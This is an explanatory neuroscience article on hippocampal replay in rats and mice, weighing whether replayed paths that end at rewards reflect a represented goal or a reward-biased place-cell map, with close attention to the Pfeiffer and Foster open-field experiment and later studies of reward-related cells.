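# Hippocampal replay that ends at rewards: a represented goal or a biased map?

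## What is hippocampal replay, and why is a path that ends at a reward ambiguous?

The hippocampus is a region of the mammalian brain that supports memory for places and events. Many of its neurons, called place cells, fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, known as the cell's place field. Different cells have different fields, so an experimenter who knows the fields can work out from the firing where a rat is. Neuroscientists call the fields, together with the connections between the cells, a cognitive map, or just a map.

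When a rat pauses, its place cells often fire in a quick sequence that traces a path. This is called hippocampal replay. In several experiments, a surprisingly large share of the replayed paths end where the rat has found food or drink. The brain may be representing a destination and generating a route to it. Alternatively, learning may have biased the brain's map, with more cells or stronger connections around rewarded places, so that even activity wandering through the map without a destination tends to end there. In most experiments, the two possibilities produce much the same paths.

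### Replay and theta sweeps

Most replay occurs during sharp-wave ripples, which are bursts of fast activity (140–250 Hz) lasting roughly 40–120 milliseconds. Ripples appear in slow-wave sleep and in waking pauses, such as when a rat eats or grooms. In *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, Widloski and Foster (2025) found that replay can also occur without a ripple, although many definitions tie the two closely together. Studies that identify events by their ripples may therefore miss some replay that studies of spiking bursts would catch.

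Researchers first observed replay during sleep. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) traces the evidence to Wilson and McNaughton, who recorded 50 to 100 place cells at a time. Pairs of cells that fired together while a rat explored also fired together in the sleep afterwards, but not in the sleep before. Lee and Wilson later found whole sequences of cell firing in sleep that matched runs along a track. A typical replay lasts 100–300 milliseconds and is about 20 times faster than the run it resembles.

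Foster and Wilson recorded awake rats that had stopped to eat at the ends of a track, and found that the place cells fired in the opposite order to the run. Both forward and reverse replay are now well established, and Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, notes that a single run along a new track is enough for reverse replay to appear. Many place cells on a track fire in only one direction of travel, so the reversed sequence never occurred while the rat was running. A replayed path therefore need not end where a journey ended. If a rat runs from a start box to a feeder and its hippocampus then replays the run in reverse, the replayed path ends at the start box.

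Theta sweeps look similar to replay but are a separate phenomenon. While an animal moves, its hippocampus shows a 6–12 Hz rhythm called theta. Within each theta cycle, place cells fire in sequence, from those with fields at or behind the animal to those with fields further ahead. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, measured both sweeps and replays in the same rats and found that the sweeps were much shorter. During a sweep, cells with neighbouring fields fire close together in time, which favours strengthening the connections between them. Sweeps may therefore establish some of the paths that replay later follows.

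### From spikes to a path

Experimenters infer a replayed path by decoding spikes rather than observing it directly, so what it means to say that a path "ended" somewhere depends partly on the details of the decoding.

The experimenter first estimates the place field of each cell *i*, which is its average firing rate fᵢ(x) when the animal is at position *x*, using only periods of movement. The best-known report of replay ending at a goal is the open-field experiment in Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*. They estimated the fields in 2 cm squares, using only periods when the rat moved faster than 5 cm per second, and then used these fields to interpret spikes from the pauses. This assumes that a cell's spikes represent the same place during a pause as during running.

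Next comes the estimate of position. Suppose that in a short window of T seconds cell *i* fires nᵢ spikes. The probability that the activity represents position *x* is then

P(x | spikes) ∝ [ ∏ᵢ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ ] × exp( −T Σᵢ fᵢ(x) )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The decoder computes the right-hand side for every position and divides each value by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one. The formula comes from Bayes' rule and two assumptions, which *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* sets out for the same kind of decoder. The first is that the cells fire independently, each with a spike count that follows a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for events that occur at random at a given average rate). The second is a uniform prior, which treats every position as equally likely before the spikes are taken into account. The uniform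 prior matters here because a prior based on where the rat spends its time would bias every estimate towards the places it visits most, usually including the reward site.

A toy case with two places, A and B, and two cells shows how the formula works. Cell 1 fires at 20 spikes per second at A and 2 at B. Cell 2 fires at 4 per second at A and 10 at B. The window T is 20 milliseconds, or 0.02 seconds. The rates at A sum to 24, so the exponential term is exp(−0.48) = 0.619. The rates at B sum to 12, so the term is exp(−0.24) = 0.787.

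| Spikes from cell 1 and cell 2 | Score for A | Score for B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 20 × 4 × 0.619 = 49.5 | 2 × 10 × 0.787 = 15.7 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0 and 2 | 4² × 0.619 = 9.9 | 10² × 0.787 = 78.7 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.619 | 0.787 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

With one spike from each cell, the answer is A, because a spike from cell 1 is ten times as likely at A as at B, while a spike from cell 2 is only two and a half times as likely at B as at A. If cell 2 fires twice and cell 1 is silent, the answer is B. With no spikes at all, as in the bottom row, the formula still gives B the higher probability, because silence is more likely where the cells fire less. To guard against artefacts at the edges of an event, Pfeiffer and Foster trimmed it until the first and last windows each held at least two spikes. An uneven map can also distort decoding in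 subtler ways.

To turn positions into a path, Pfeiffer and Foster looked for bursts, when the rat was nearly still and the combined firing of all the cells rose more than three standard deviations above its average. They slid a 20-millisecond window through each burst in steps of 5 milliseconds and took the most probable position in each window. They kept the longest run of estimates in which each lay within 20 cm of the one before, and discarded the burst if the run had fewer than ten steps or covered less than 40 cm from start to finish. Between a quarter and 44 per cent of the candidate bursts in a session passed these tests. In the toy case, a window with one spike from each cell followed by a window with two from cell 2 would be a very short path from A to B.

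The endpoint is the most probable position in the last window of the surviving run. This definition doesn't refer to a destination. The path ends because the burst of firing died down or the next estimate jumped too far. Pfeiffer describes a further complication with long paths. Davidson and colleagues found that replay on a ten-metre track moved at a fairly steady speed and took more than half a second to cover it, so a single path stretched over several ripples in a row. An analysis that splits such a path at the ripples will count stopping points in the middle as endpoints. Endpoints are also imprecise. Pfeiffer and Foster divided their two-metre arena into 36 regions, one per reward well, so a path that "ends at a well" ends somewhere in a square about 33 cm wide around it.

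Researchers test whether a path is real by shuffling the data, either reassigning spikes to the wrong cells or moving the place fields, and measuring how often the scrambled data yield an equally good path. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues warn that some shuffles are too lenient because they treat spikes as more independent than they are in a real brain, and *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* (2026) still describes detecting individual replays as an unsolved problem. Even a strict shuffle of this kind shows only that the burst forms a path. Testing whether paths end at rewards more often than expected requires a different comparison, against an estimate of where they would end if no goal were involved.

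### Where paths begin

Awake replay tends to start at the animal's current position, a tendency called initiation bias. A simple explanation is that sensory input is already driving the cells whose fields cover that position, so they fire first and the activity spreads from there. This cannot explain every replay. *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* (2019) points to replays that begin at remote places, and Karlsson and Frank recorded replay of one environment while the rat was in another.

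The bias complicates the study of where replays end, because rats pause at reward sites to eat or drink. When a rat drinks at a well, its replays start there, so the well will rank near the top in a count of the places that replay represents most, wherever the paths lead. Pfeiffer and Foster therefore separated the replays that began at the rewarded well from those that began elsewhere. When they counted how strongly replay represented each place, they also left out everything within 15 cm of the rat.

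The ambiguity is greater on a track. If there is food at both ends and the rat pauses at both, a full-length replay in either direction starts at one reward site and ends at the other. In an open arena, a path can end almost anywhere, so a cluster of endpoints at one well is more informative.

### Three accounts of the same endpoint

On the goal-coding account, a representation of the current goal, either in the hippocampus or in a region that feeds into it, determines where replay ends. Pfeiffer sketches a version with two overlapping maps, one of places and one of how each place relates to an important location. He builds on a finding by Sarel and colleagues that some hippocampal neurons in bats fire according to the distance and direction to a goal. If the goal moves while the map of places stays the same, replay should end at the new site as soon as the animal has learned of the change,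 and paths to the old site should become rarer.

The biased-sampling account doesn't require replay to represent a goal. Replay samples a learned map that is uneven, perhaps because there are extra place fields near the reward, stronger connections between the cells there, or approaches that the rat has run many times. Pfeiffer describes how the connections alone could produce paths that end at the reward. Activity starts at the rat's position, inhibition confines it to one spot at a time, and at each step it passes to the neighbouring cells with the strongest connections. If connections get stronger towards the reward, the activity drifts there. If the goal moves and the map stays the same, endpoints should stay at the old site. However, these recordings show place fields and not synapses, so connections might change after a few rewards at a new well while every field stays where it was.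 Endpoints that shift while fields stay stable are therefore strong evidence against an explanation based on extra cells, but weaker evidence against one based on connections. How much they count against the latter depends largely on how fast the endpoints shift.

The value-updating account starts from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from reward. For each action at each place, the agent stores a value, which is the reward it expects to follow. *Exploring replay* (2025) explains Mattar and Daw's version, in which each replayed step recomputes one stored value from a model of the environment. Replay goes to the steps where recomputing would most improve later behaviour. A step's priority depends on how much better the agent would act after the update and how much it expects to be in that place. When the goal moves, the stored values are too low around the new site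 and too high around the old one. Replay should visit the new site and the places leading to it, and may return to the old one as long as corrections there would change what the animal does. Once the values settle, that reason for replay should weaken, even though the animal still travels to the goal every few minutes.

The accounts can also be combined. Yu and colleagues suggest that theta sweeps point to the goal during movement and strengthen connections along the way, and that replay then follows those connections. In that case, the earlier theta sweeps would represent the goal, and replay itself would sample a biased map.

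*Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (2021) reports on a task in which rats had to remember a reward location and return to it. Over the course of correct trials, replay came to end at the reward location, but on error trials it did not. This difference fits several explanations. On error trials, the rats may have had the wrong goal or none, the connections around the reward may not have strengthened enough, or the stored values may have been out of date.

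A replayed path that ends at a reward remains ambiguous even if the rat then runs it. If strong connections draw replay toward the reward, the replayed path will usually match the path of a rat that is heading there anyway. *Awake replay* (2025), a review of the rodent evidence, finds only marginal support for the idea that awake replay guides immediate decisions, but a goal could still determine where replay ends even if the rat doesn't use the path at that moment.

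### Four descriptions of one well

Much of the ambiguity arises because a single place usually fits four descriptions at once. In Pfeiffer and Foster's task, one well, the Home well, stays fixed for a session. Between visits to it, the rat has to search for reward at unpredictable Random wells.

The Home well is the current goal only while the rat is trying to reach it. Just after the rat has drunk there and set off to search, the Home well is no longer the goal, although nothing else about it has changed. It is still a past reward site, as are the Random well the rat emptied a minute ago and the previous day's Home well. If replay ends at all of these equally, the current goal probably doesn't determine the endpoint.

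The reward site is also a place the rat visits often. Experimenters usually measure this by the time a rat spends there, but a rat may sit for minutes in a corner that it seldom enters. Familiarity with the path is a separate factor, because a rat can know a reward well thoroughly and still arrive from a direction it has never used.

Finally, unusually many cells may have place fields at the Home well. Pfeiffer and Foster recorded between 103 and 250 active cells per session, a large number for the time, but Pfeiffer estimates that tens of thousands of neurons may help represent one path. An even spread of fields in this sample makes an even map more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Counting fields will also miss a place where the usual number of cells fire at unusually high rates.

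## What did the 2013 open-field experiment show?

Pfeiffer and Foster designed a task in which a rat had to return repeatedly to one remembered place from changing starting points. They trained four rats in a black, two-metre square arena with 36 identical wells in the floor, and recorded each rat on two consecutive days. Tubes ran under the floor, so an experimenter could fill or empty any well without a sound or a visible cue.

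At the start of a session, only the Home well held chocolate milk. Once the rat had drunk it, the experimenter filled one of the other 35 wells at random. When the rat found that Random well, the experimenter filled the Home well again, and the two kept alternating. A trial was one round trip from Home to the Random well and back, and no cue marked the switch between legs. The rats had practised these rules for weeks, but each day's Home well was one that had never been Home before, though they had occasionally drunk from it as a Random well.

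The rats learned the new location within the session. They reached Home faster and by shorter routes than the Random wells. The two legs of a trial join the same two wells, so the shortest route is equally long in both directions, and a rat that could smell the milk would have done about as well on both. The rats also seem to have understood that Home and Random wells alternated. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (Pfeiffer, 2022) reanalyzed the same recordings and found that rats searching for a Random well crossed the Home well no more often than any other. If they had learned only that Home was the well most likely to hold milk, they would have kept checking it.

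Pfeiffer and Foster identified 2,028 replayed paths, which they called trajectory events, across the eight sessions, with between 144 and 373 per session. The events lasted 104 milliseconds on average, and the longest covered just under two metres. All had p-values of 0.02 or less in both shuffle tests, and the great majority coincided with sharp-wave ripples.

### Where the paths ended

To keep initiation bias out of the result, Pfeiffer and Foster separated "home-events", which occurred while the rat was at the Home well, from "away-events", which occurred while it was anywhere else. The endpoint result concerns only the away-events. Ripples and replays were about as frequent at Home as at the Random wells.

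For each day, they pooled the away-events of all four rats and counted how many ended in the region around each of the 36 wells. They then asked whether the count for Home was too high to belong with the rest, using Grubbs' test for outliers. The test takes the most extreme value, subtracts the mean of all the values and divides by their standard deviation:

G = (x_Home − x̄) / s

It then compares G with what chance would produce if the values for all 36 wells came from the same bell curve. The largest of 36 such values usually lies a little over two standard deviations above the mean. The p-value for Home was 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ on the first day and 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ on the second, which for 36 wells puts Home roughly 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. The test is valid only if the values roughly follow a bell curve, and a separate check found no significant departure from one.

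Pfeiffer and Foster ran the same test on a second measure, the decoded probability at each well summed over every window of every away-event path. Home was again an outlier, but less clearly, with p-values of 2.3 × 10⁻² and 1.1 × 10⁻² (about 3.0 to 3.3 standard deviations). Some weakening is expected because this measure tests where replay stops less directly than the endpoint count does. A path one metre long crosses about three of the 33 cm regions, so most of its probability falls away from its endpoint, and the total also includes paths that pass through a well on the way to another.

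When the Home well moved on the second day, the cluster moved with it. This rules out fixed features of the arena, such as a well's position near the middle, as the cause of the cluster. It is weaker evidence against a learned bias in the map, because the rats had a whole session to learn the second location and the test averages over that session.

Grubbs' test compares Home with the other wells, not with a prediction of where paths would end if the rat had the same map and experience but no goal, so the case for a goal depends on the controls. The test also doesn't show how consistent the effect was from rat to rat, because the data were pooled first.

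### Time spent at the well

The simplest alternative is that replay favours places where the rat has spent a lot of time. Pfeiffer and Foster compared Home with wells where the rat had spent more time during the session and with wells where it had spent less. The away-events represented Home more strongly than either group. On the first day, the p-values were 0.0029 for the comparison with the wells with more time and 0.000085 for the wells with less. Both were far smaller on the second day.

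If time spent at a place determined how strongly replay represents it, then among the wells other than Home, those with more time should have been represented more strongly than those with less. They weren't (p = 0.91 and 0.82), so occupancy is a poor explanation of the Home result.

But the paths to Home were probably exceptionally familiar, because every return leg ended there and the legs began all over the arena. If replay follows connections that strengthen each time the rat runs an approach, Home would have an advantage that time spent at the well doesn't measure.

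### Place fields, and which came first

A second alternative is that more place cells fire at Home than elsewhere. Pfeiffer and Foster found place fields throughout the arena, and they state that neither occupancy nor the spatial distribution of the fields could account for the extra representation of Home. The main text reports this in one sentence, and the measurements are in supplementary figures. Pfeiffer's later reanalysis also found no excess firing at the Home well. This is good evidence against an explanation based on extra cells, but not against one based on stronger connections.

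Pfeiffer and Foster were more guarded in their discussion, where they allowed that low-level mechanisms, such as an uneven distribution of firing rates, might have contributed to the replayed paths, although these did not account for how precisely the paths depicted the goal. They added that it was "equally possible" that the replay caused the uneven firing.

That remark complicates the control. Suppose that a goal signal makes replay end at Home, and that each such replay slightly raises the firing of the cells that represent Home. The map would be uneven by the end of the session, and a researcher who adjusted for this would remove part of the goal's effect. The reverse error is also possible, because once replay had distorted the map, the distortion could draw later replays to Home without any further goal signal. Firing averaged over a session can't show whether the replays or the uneven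 map came first. Finding out would require changing replay and then measuring the place fields.

### The previous Random well

Perhaps replay just returns to wherever the rat last found reward. The task can test this by comparing two equally recent reward sites. When the rat is at a Random well, the last other place where it drank is Home, which is worth going to next. When the rat is at Home, that place is the Random well it has just emptied, and it is never supposed to go back there.

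The Random well changed on every trial, so Pfeiffer and Foster couldn't add up the decoded probability at a fixed spot. Instead, they rotated each home-event around the rat's position and scaled it so that the previous Random well fell on a standard point, which let them average the events. They did the same with the away-events, using Home as the target. As a further check, they aligned the home-events to the next Random well, whose location the rat could not have known. In each case, they divided the probability at the target by the probability at the rat's position.

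By this measure, the away-events represented Home much more strongly than the home-events represented the previous Random well (p = 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ on the first day and 3.1 × 10⁻²⁰ on the second). Home was also represented more strongly than the next Random well, although the difference was far less clear on the first day (p = 9.9 × 10⁻³) than on the second (p = 1.3 × 10⁻¹³). P-values don't measure the size of an effect, but this pattern hints that the home-events represented the previous Random well even more weakly than the next one, which the rat knew nothing about. Similarly, Pfeiffer and Foster found that the home-events tended to point away from the route the rat had just run. They suggest that this may be because going back was never correct. If so, it counts against any account in which replay simply follows the connections the rat used last.

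This control can't match the wells for number of rewards. By the end of the nineteenth trial, the Home well had supplied 20 rewards, counting the one that began the session. Nineteen Random wells had supplied one each, and the remaining 16 wells had supplied none. The previous Random well wasn't the goal, but it had also supplied far fewer rewards than Home, so a bias in the map that builds up over many rewards would produce the same result. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would have needed a well that had supplied as many rewards as Home but that the rat had no current reason to visit. The task didn't include one.

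### New pairs of start and goal

In the first 19 trials of each day, the experimenters never used the same Random well twice, so each return to Home started from a new place. The Home well was also new each day, so the rat had never made that journey as a trip to Home. When Pfeiffer and Foster repeated the analysis on these trials alone, the away-events still over-represented Home in replay.

This addresses the possibility that replay is a recording of a particular run, because on those trials the rat had not previously returned from that well to Home. However, the path could still be mostly familiar. Neighbouring wells were about 33 cm apart in an arena the rats knew well, so a return from one Random well could share most of its length with the return from the well beside it. Replay that joined familiar pieces of path, with a learned bias toward those leading to Home, would produce the same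 result without representing a goal.

A simpler possibility is that the rat was replaying its last search in reverse. It had left the Home well, searched, and found the Random well, so a reverse replay would begin at the Random well and end at Home. This would produce the right start and endpoint on every new pair of wells, without planning.

Pfeiffer and Foster compared replayed paths with the rat's actual movements, which helps show whether the away-events retraced the search that had just ended. They drew rings around the rat's position, starting at 15 cm and spaced 2 cm apart. At each ring, they measured the angle between the point where the replayed path crossed it and the point where the rat's next path would cross it. They then did the same for the path by which the rat had arrived. If the away-events were retracing the search, they should lie closer to the path of arrival. They lay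 much closer to the path the rat was about to take, both overall (p = 8.6 × 10⁻³¹) and in the first 19 trials alone (p = 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰). So most away-events were probably not reverse replays of the search that had just ended, though some could still have been reverse replays of older searches.

During away-events, the replays matched the rat's next path better than the direction it was facing, and the rats showed no tendency to face Home or the start of their next path. So the rats weren't simply replaying whatever lay in front of them, either.

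These tests treat each replay as a separate observation, but the roughly 2,000 replays came from four rats. A tiny p-value is therefore good evidence that the pattern exists in these recordings, but much weaker evidence about how it would vary in a larger group of animals.

### When the rat went somewhere else

The most informative comparison has one of the weaker statistical results. Pfeiffer and Foster divided away-events by whether the rat's next path ended at or crossed Home. Replays represented Home less strongly when the rat then went elsewhere (p = 9.6 × 10⁻³). In both groups, the replayed path matched the rat's next path better than its previous one.

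Both groups come from the same sessions, with the Home well in the same place, and the experimenters decoded them with the same cells and place fields. Any advantage Home had over the whole session, such as more total reward, more time spent there or extra place cells, therefore applied to both groups. If replay sampled a map that stayed the same all session, it should have represented Home about equally often whether or not the rat went there next, provided the starting points were similar. The goal-coding account predicts a difference, because Home was more likely to be the goal when the rat was about to go there. None of the other controls keeps the rat's reward history so nearly constant while the probable goal changes.

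It is still a correlation. The rats decided where to go, and the experimenters sorted the replays afterwards, so anything else that differed between the two kinds of departure could be responsible. One candidate is how far the session had progressed. The rats' routes to Home were still improving over the first six trials or so, and the connections around Home may have been strengthening as well. An invented example shows how this could produce the result with no goal involved:

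| Part of session | Share of away-events ending at Home | Events before Home-seeking | Events before other departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 20 | 80 |
| Late | 40% | 80 | 20 |

Within each part of the session, the share of replays that end at Home is the same whatever the rat does next. But the Home-seeking group consists mainly of late replays, so 34 of its 100 replays end at Home (2 early and 32 late), compared with 16 of 100 in the other group (8 early and 8 late). This difference comes from pooling early and late replays, and comparing departures from the same few trials would remove it.

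The rat's position could have a similar effect. If the rat pauses near Home, a short replay is more likely to reach Home, and so is the rat's next path, especially since a path that merely crossed Home counted as Home-seeking. The two groups may also differ in what the rat had just been doing. An away-event is any replay that occurred away from Home, whether the rat had just drunk at a Random well or was in the middle of a fruitless search. The rat is more likely to head for Home after drinking at a Random well, and a recent drink might change replay in ways unrelated to where the rat is going.

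The replays might also have influenced where the rat went, rather than reflecting a goal it already had. Suppose that a biased map makes some replays end at Home and others elsewhere, more or less by chance, and that the rat tends to follow whichever path it has just replayed. Replays before trips to Home would then represent Home more strongly, as Pfeiffer and Foster found, even though no goal existed beforehand to determine where they ended.

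Both accounts could also be partly right. Replay represented Home less strongly in one group than in the other, which could happen if a biased map gave Home a constant advantage and a goal signal added to it on some departures. The goal-coding account explains this result directly, but a completely fixed map is hard to reconcile with it unless one of these other differences explains it.

### Only one remembered goal

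Pfeiffer and Foster concluded that simple models in which the hippocampus stores routes from direct experience cannot easily explain the replay of paths between new pairs of start and goal, or the change in replay between trips to Home and trips elsewhere. They conceded that such models might do better if place-cell activity also depended on the goal, as a kind of context. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* (2017) describes a computer model along these lines. It stores a memory of the goal in the connections from the cortex to the hippocampus and generates sequences towards the goal, including along new paths over familiar ground. The model therefore still needs a goal, even though it stores no individual routes. It doesn't establish that the rats' brains worked this way. In a commentary on the experiment, Schmidt and Redish listed how the sequences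 are generated among the questions still to be explored.

The task made that process hard to identify because it gave the rat only one remembered destination at a time. When the rat wasn't heading for Home, it was usually looking for a well whose location it couldn't know. The experiment therefore compares replay when the rat had a known goal with replay when it had none, or had one that the experimenters couldn't identify, but never compares two known goals. If two wells had provided reward equally often and a signal told the rat which one to visit next, replay endpoints would switch with the signal under the goal-coding account, whereas a map biased only by past reward would favour both wells equally.

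Much of the later work had the same limitation. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) notes that most studies had used either a fixed goal or different goals that the animal reached by different routes, so it remained unclear how changing only the goal affects the sequences before a journey. Yu and colleagues did later extend the basic finding beyond the open field. They found that ripple sequences during pauses in a honeycomb-shaped maze were also directed towards the goal, and that these sequences resembled the goal-directed theta sweeps more than the paths the rats had previously taken.

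## Does reward distort the hippocampal map, and does replay add to the distortion?

Pfeiffer and Foster found no excess of place fields at the Home well, but in several other tasks place fields do cluster around rewards. This clustering could explain why replay ends at rewards, unless replay caused the clustering, which Pfeiffer and Foster thought possible.

Most of the relevant recordings come from CA1, the hippocampus's main output region, which receives much of its input from the neighbouring region CA3.

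### How a map becomes uneven

The simplest distortion is a surplus of place fields near the reward. More fields may form there, or fields there may last longer. *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits*, a review of experiments that film neurons through a microscope, attributes the surplus mainly to the longer survival of fields near the reward, called selective stabilization. In one of these experiments, mice ran along a virtual track with a reward and a landmark in separate places. Fields became concentrated at both, but at different speeds and through different molecular mechanisms involving Shank2, a protein that supports the structure of synapses.

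New place fields can appear within a single lap. One mechanism is behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity, in which an intense burst in a CA1 cell strengthens inputs active in the few seconds before or after it. If reward makes such bursts more likely, new fields will cluster around the reward.

Existing fields can also move. When mice learned that the reward had shifted to the landmark, some cells that had fired at the old reward site began to fire at the new one, and other nearby cells began firing there later.

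Even if no place field moves, cells with fields at the reward may fire faster. Ripples could cause this by strengthening the connections between cells with fields in the same place, which fire together during a ripple.

Finally, some cells may fire at the reward wherever it is. If the reward doesn't move, such a cell is indistinguishable from a place cell. The reward signal may come from the lateral entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus and has some cells that fire just before a reward site and others that fire just after it. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (2026) uses a computer model to propose that these inputs could account for the crowding.

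Unlike an ordinary place cell that fires at the reward site, a cell that keeps firing at the reward when the reward moves comes close to representing the goal. But a decoder counts a spike from either kind of cell as evidence that the replayed path has reached the reward site.

### Goals that change every day

An experiment with rats on a cheeseboard maze, a board covered with small wells, separated learning where food is from merely eating it there. Each day, the experimenters hid food in three new wells. On each of 40 trials, the rat had to collect all three pieces and return to a start box for another reward. The rat also explored the board without food before the session and two hours after it. The experimenters measured the share of cells with place fields centred within a 10 cm circle around one of the day's wells.

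In CA1, this share rose from 9 per cent before learning to 20 per cent afterwards, while in CA3 it was 10 per cent before and 11 per cent after. These figures exclude spikes during ripples, so the rise isn't just replay of the goals being counted as ordinary place firing. The test sessions had no food, so the cells weren't responding to eating.

In another version of the task, the experimenters marked the three wells with visible cues. The rats ate as much, ran similar paths and spent about as long at the wells, but they didn't have to remember where the wells were. In the later test, they showed no preference for the wells, and the share of cells with fields there hadn't risen. So reward, time spent and repeated routes weren't enough to make the map uneven. The start box supports the same conclusion, because the rats were rewarded there on every trial, day after day, yet the share of cells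 with fields there didn't change significantly over a session.

The experimenters also gave some rats CPP, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which much synaptic strengthening depends on. These rats still learned where the wells were, and fields still gathered there during the session. Two hours later, the rats had forgotten the locations and the extra fields there were gone. An uneven map can form while these receptors are blocked, but it doesn't seem to last.

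Among rats not given the drug, those with a larger share of cells firing at the goals by the end of learning tended to visit those wells more in the later test (r = 0.51). This correlation links the distortion to memory of the goals. It doesn't show whether the cells represented current goals or past reward sites, because the three wells were both during the test.

### Cells that follow the reward

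Gauthier and Tank (2018), in *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, asked whether the extra cells near a reward are place cells. Their mice ran along a virtual corridor and received a drop of water at 366 cm. A microscope recorded thousands of cells in CA1 and the subiculum, another output region. Place fields covered most of the corridor evenly, but there was a cluster centred on 355 cm with a standard deviation of 25 cm.

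Gauthier and Tank then switched the water reward back and forth between 366 cm and 166 cm. Most cells with a field in both conditions either kept it in the same place or moved it to an apparently random one, but 4.2 per cent of them, or 0.8 per cent of all recorded cells, followed the reward. About a third of the cells that followed the reward fired before it at both sites, so they can't have been responding to the water.

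Gauthier and Tank switched a separate group of mice between two corridors with different scenery. Most place cells fired at unrelated positions in the two corridors, but cells that had fired near the reward in one tended to fire near it in the other. To measure how consistent this was, they fitted the data with a mixture of two hypotheses, that the surplus of cells firing near the reward came from a fresh set in each corridor and that it came from the same cells in both. The fit attributed the whole surplus to the same cells (100.0 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 99.6 to 100.0). The remaining place cells' firing positions were spread evenly along the corridors.

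This is a problem for any biased-sampling account that relies on extra place cells, at least in this task. But it isn't evidence of a goal signal in replay, because Gauthier and Tank recorded the cells while the mice ran, and their imaging method is poorly suited to events as fast as replay. The task also had only one reward site at a time, so a cell that followed the reward may have tracked either the current goal or the last place water had arrived.

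Reward cells are easy to miss because they are rare. They made up 4.4 per cent of CA1 cells in the two-corridor experiment and 0.8 per cent of all cells when the reward moved. At those rates, a recording of 103 to 250 cells, like Pfeiffer and Foster's, would include about one to eleven reward cells.

Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, found a larger population of reward-related cells, with fields spread farther from the reward. They imaged CA1 in 11 mice on a 450 cm virtual track with an unmarked 50 cm reward zone that moved seven times in two weeks. After a move within the same environment, 21 per cent of place cells kept their fields. Averaged over all the moves, another 16 per cent were "reward-relative", meaning that their fields shifted with the reward. A reward-relative cell that fired a metre before the old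 zone would fire about a metre before the new one. Together, these cells formed a sequence that stretched from one reward to the next.

The share of place cells that were reward-relative grew from 13.7 per cent at the first move to 19.4 per cent at the last. The growth was concentrated within 50 cm of the start of the reward zone, while the share further away stayed stable. Some of these cells may have been following the animal's movements, since a mouse that expects a reward slows down and starts licking. Sosa and colleagues fitted a statistical model with position on the track, position relative to reward, receipt of reward and several measures of movement. Position relative to reward was the best predictor for 33 per cent of the reward-relative cells that the model fitted well, and running speed was the best for 21 per cent. Counting only the cells for which position relative to reward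 was the best or second-best predictor reduces the reward-relative share to about 9 per cent of place cells.

Gauthier and Tank describe a class of cells dedicated to reward, whereas Sosa and colleagues saw cells join and leave the reward-relative population from day to day. The results may be compatible, because Gauthier and Tank compared blocks within a session and Sosa and colleagues followed cells over two weeks. Location in the hippocampus may also matter. *Different encoding of reward location in dorsal and intermediate hippocampus* found that different cells in dorsal CA1 encoded the reward location as it changed, while in intermediate CA1, further along the hippocampus, the same cells fired in anticipation of reward at several locations. Experimenters who took rats through five tasks with different reward sites and surroundings found a continuum between place cells and reward cells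 rather than two clear groups.

In the experiment by Sosa and colleagues, the reward-relative population changed about two trials before the mice changed where they licked. Part of the map can therefore follow a reward within a session, often before behaviour does. If replay endpoints moved to a new reward site equally fast, that alone wouldn't rule out an uneven map as the cause.

### Why some tasks produce crowding and others don't

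| Animals and task | Reward sites | Surplus of fields near reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Rats, cheeseboard, hidden food | Three new wells each day | Yes, from 9% to 20% of CA1 cells |
| Rats, cheeseboard, marked food | Three new wells each day | No |
| Mice, cheeseboard, hidden water | Three new wells each day | No |
| Mice, virtual corridors (Gauthier and Tank) | One site at a time, sometimes alternating | Yes, from reward cells |
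| Mice, virtual track (Sosa and colleagues) | One zone, moved seven times | Yes, growing with experience |
| Rats, open field (Pfeiffer and Foster) | One fixed well per day, plus random wells | None detected |

The rats on the cheeseboard had new goals every day and developed a surplus of fields around them within 40 trials. Crowding around reward therefore can't require the goal to stay fixed for a long time, although a long-fixed goal has been suggested as the condition for it.

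Repeated routes are a more plausible cause, since the animals on virtual tracks had only one route and Pfeiffer and Foster's rats reached Home from all over the arena. Repetition may contribute, but it isn't enough on its own. The rats with marked wells also repeated their routes, and the mice on the cheeseboard were running short, stereotyped paths after five to ten trials, yet neither group showed a surplus.

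Sosa and colleagues found that crowding grew over two weeks of training in mice, but they suggest that it may fade again in highly trained animals. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had practised for weeks, which could help explain their even map, although their Home well was new each day. Sosa and colleagues also point to uncertainty as a possible cause of crowding. They withheld the reward at random on about 15 per cent of trials, and earlier work suggests that uncertain rewards increase over-representation.

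The need to remember the location explains the difference between hidden and marked food in rats. It can't explain why the mice on the cheeseboard showed no surplus, because they had to remember three hidden wells, and did, in a task much like the rats'. Species may be the reason, or it may be that the experimenters were silencing some of the mice's cells at the goals, as described below. The published comparisons don't single out one cause, so researchers can't safely infer from the kind of task whether a map is even. They have to measure the map in the same animals as the replay.

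### Replay and new place fields

Pfeiffer and Foster's recordings can also help show whether replay changes the map. Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, reanalyzed them to test the theory that when an animal discovers something important, such as a reward or a wall, replay adds information about it to the rest of the map. In this theory, as a replayed path moves away from Home, the brain tracks the distance and direction back, and hippocampal cells store this information with each place along the way. A cell might then begin to fire 60 cm south-east of Home, even if the rat hadn't walked through that spot since learning where Home was.

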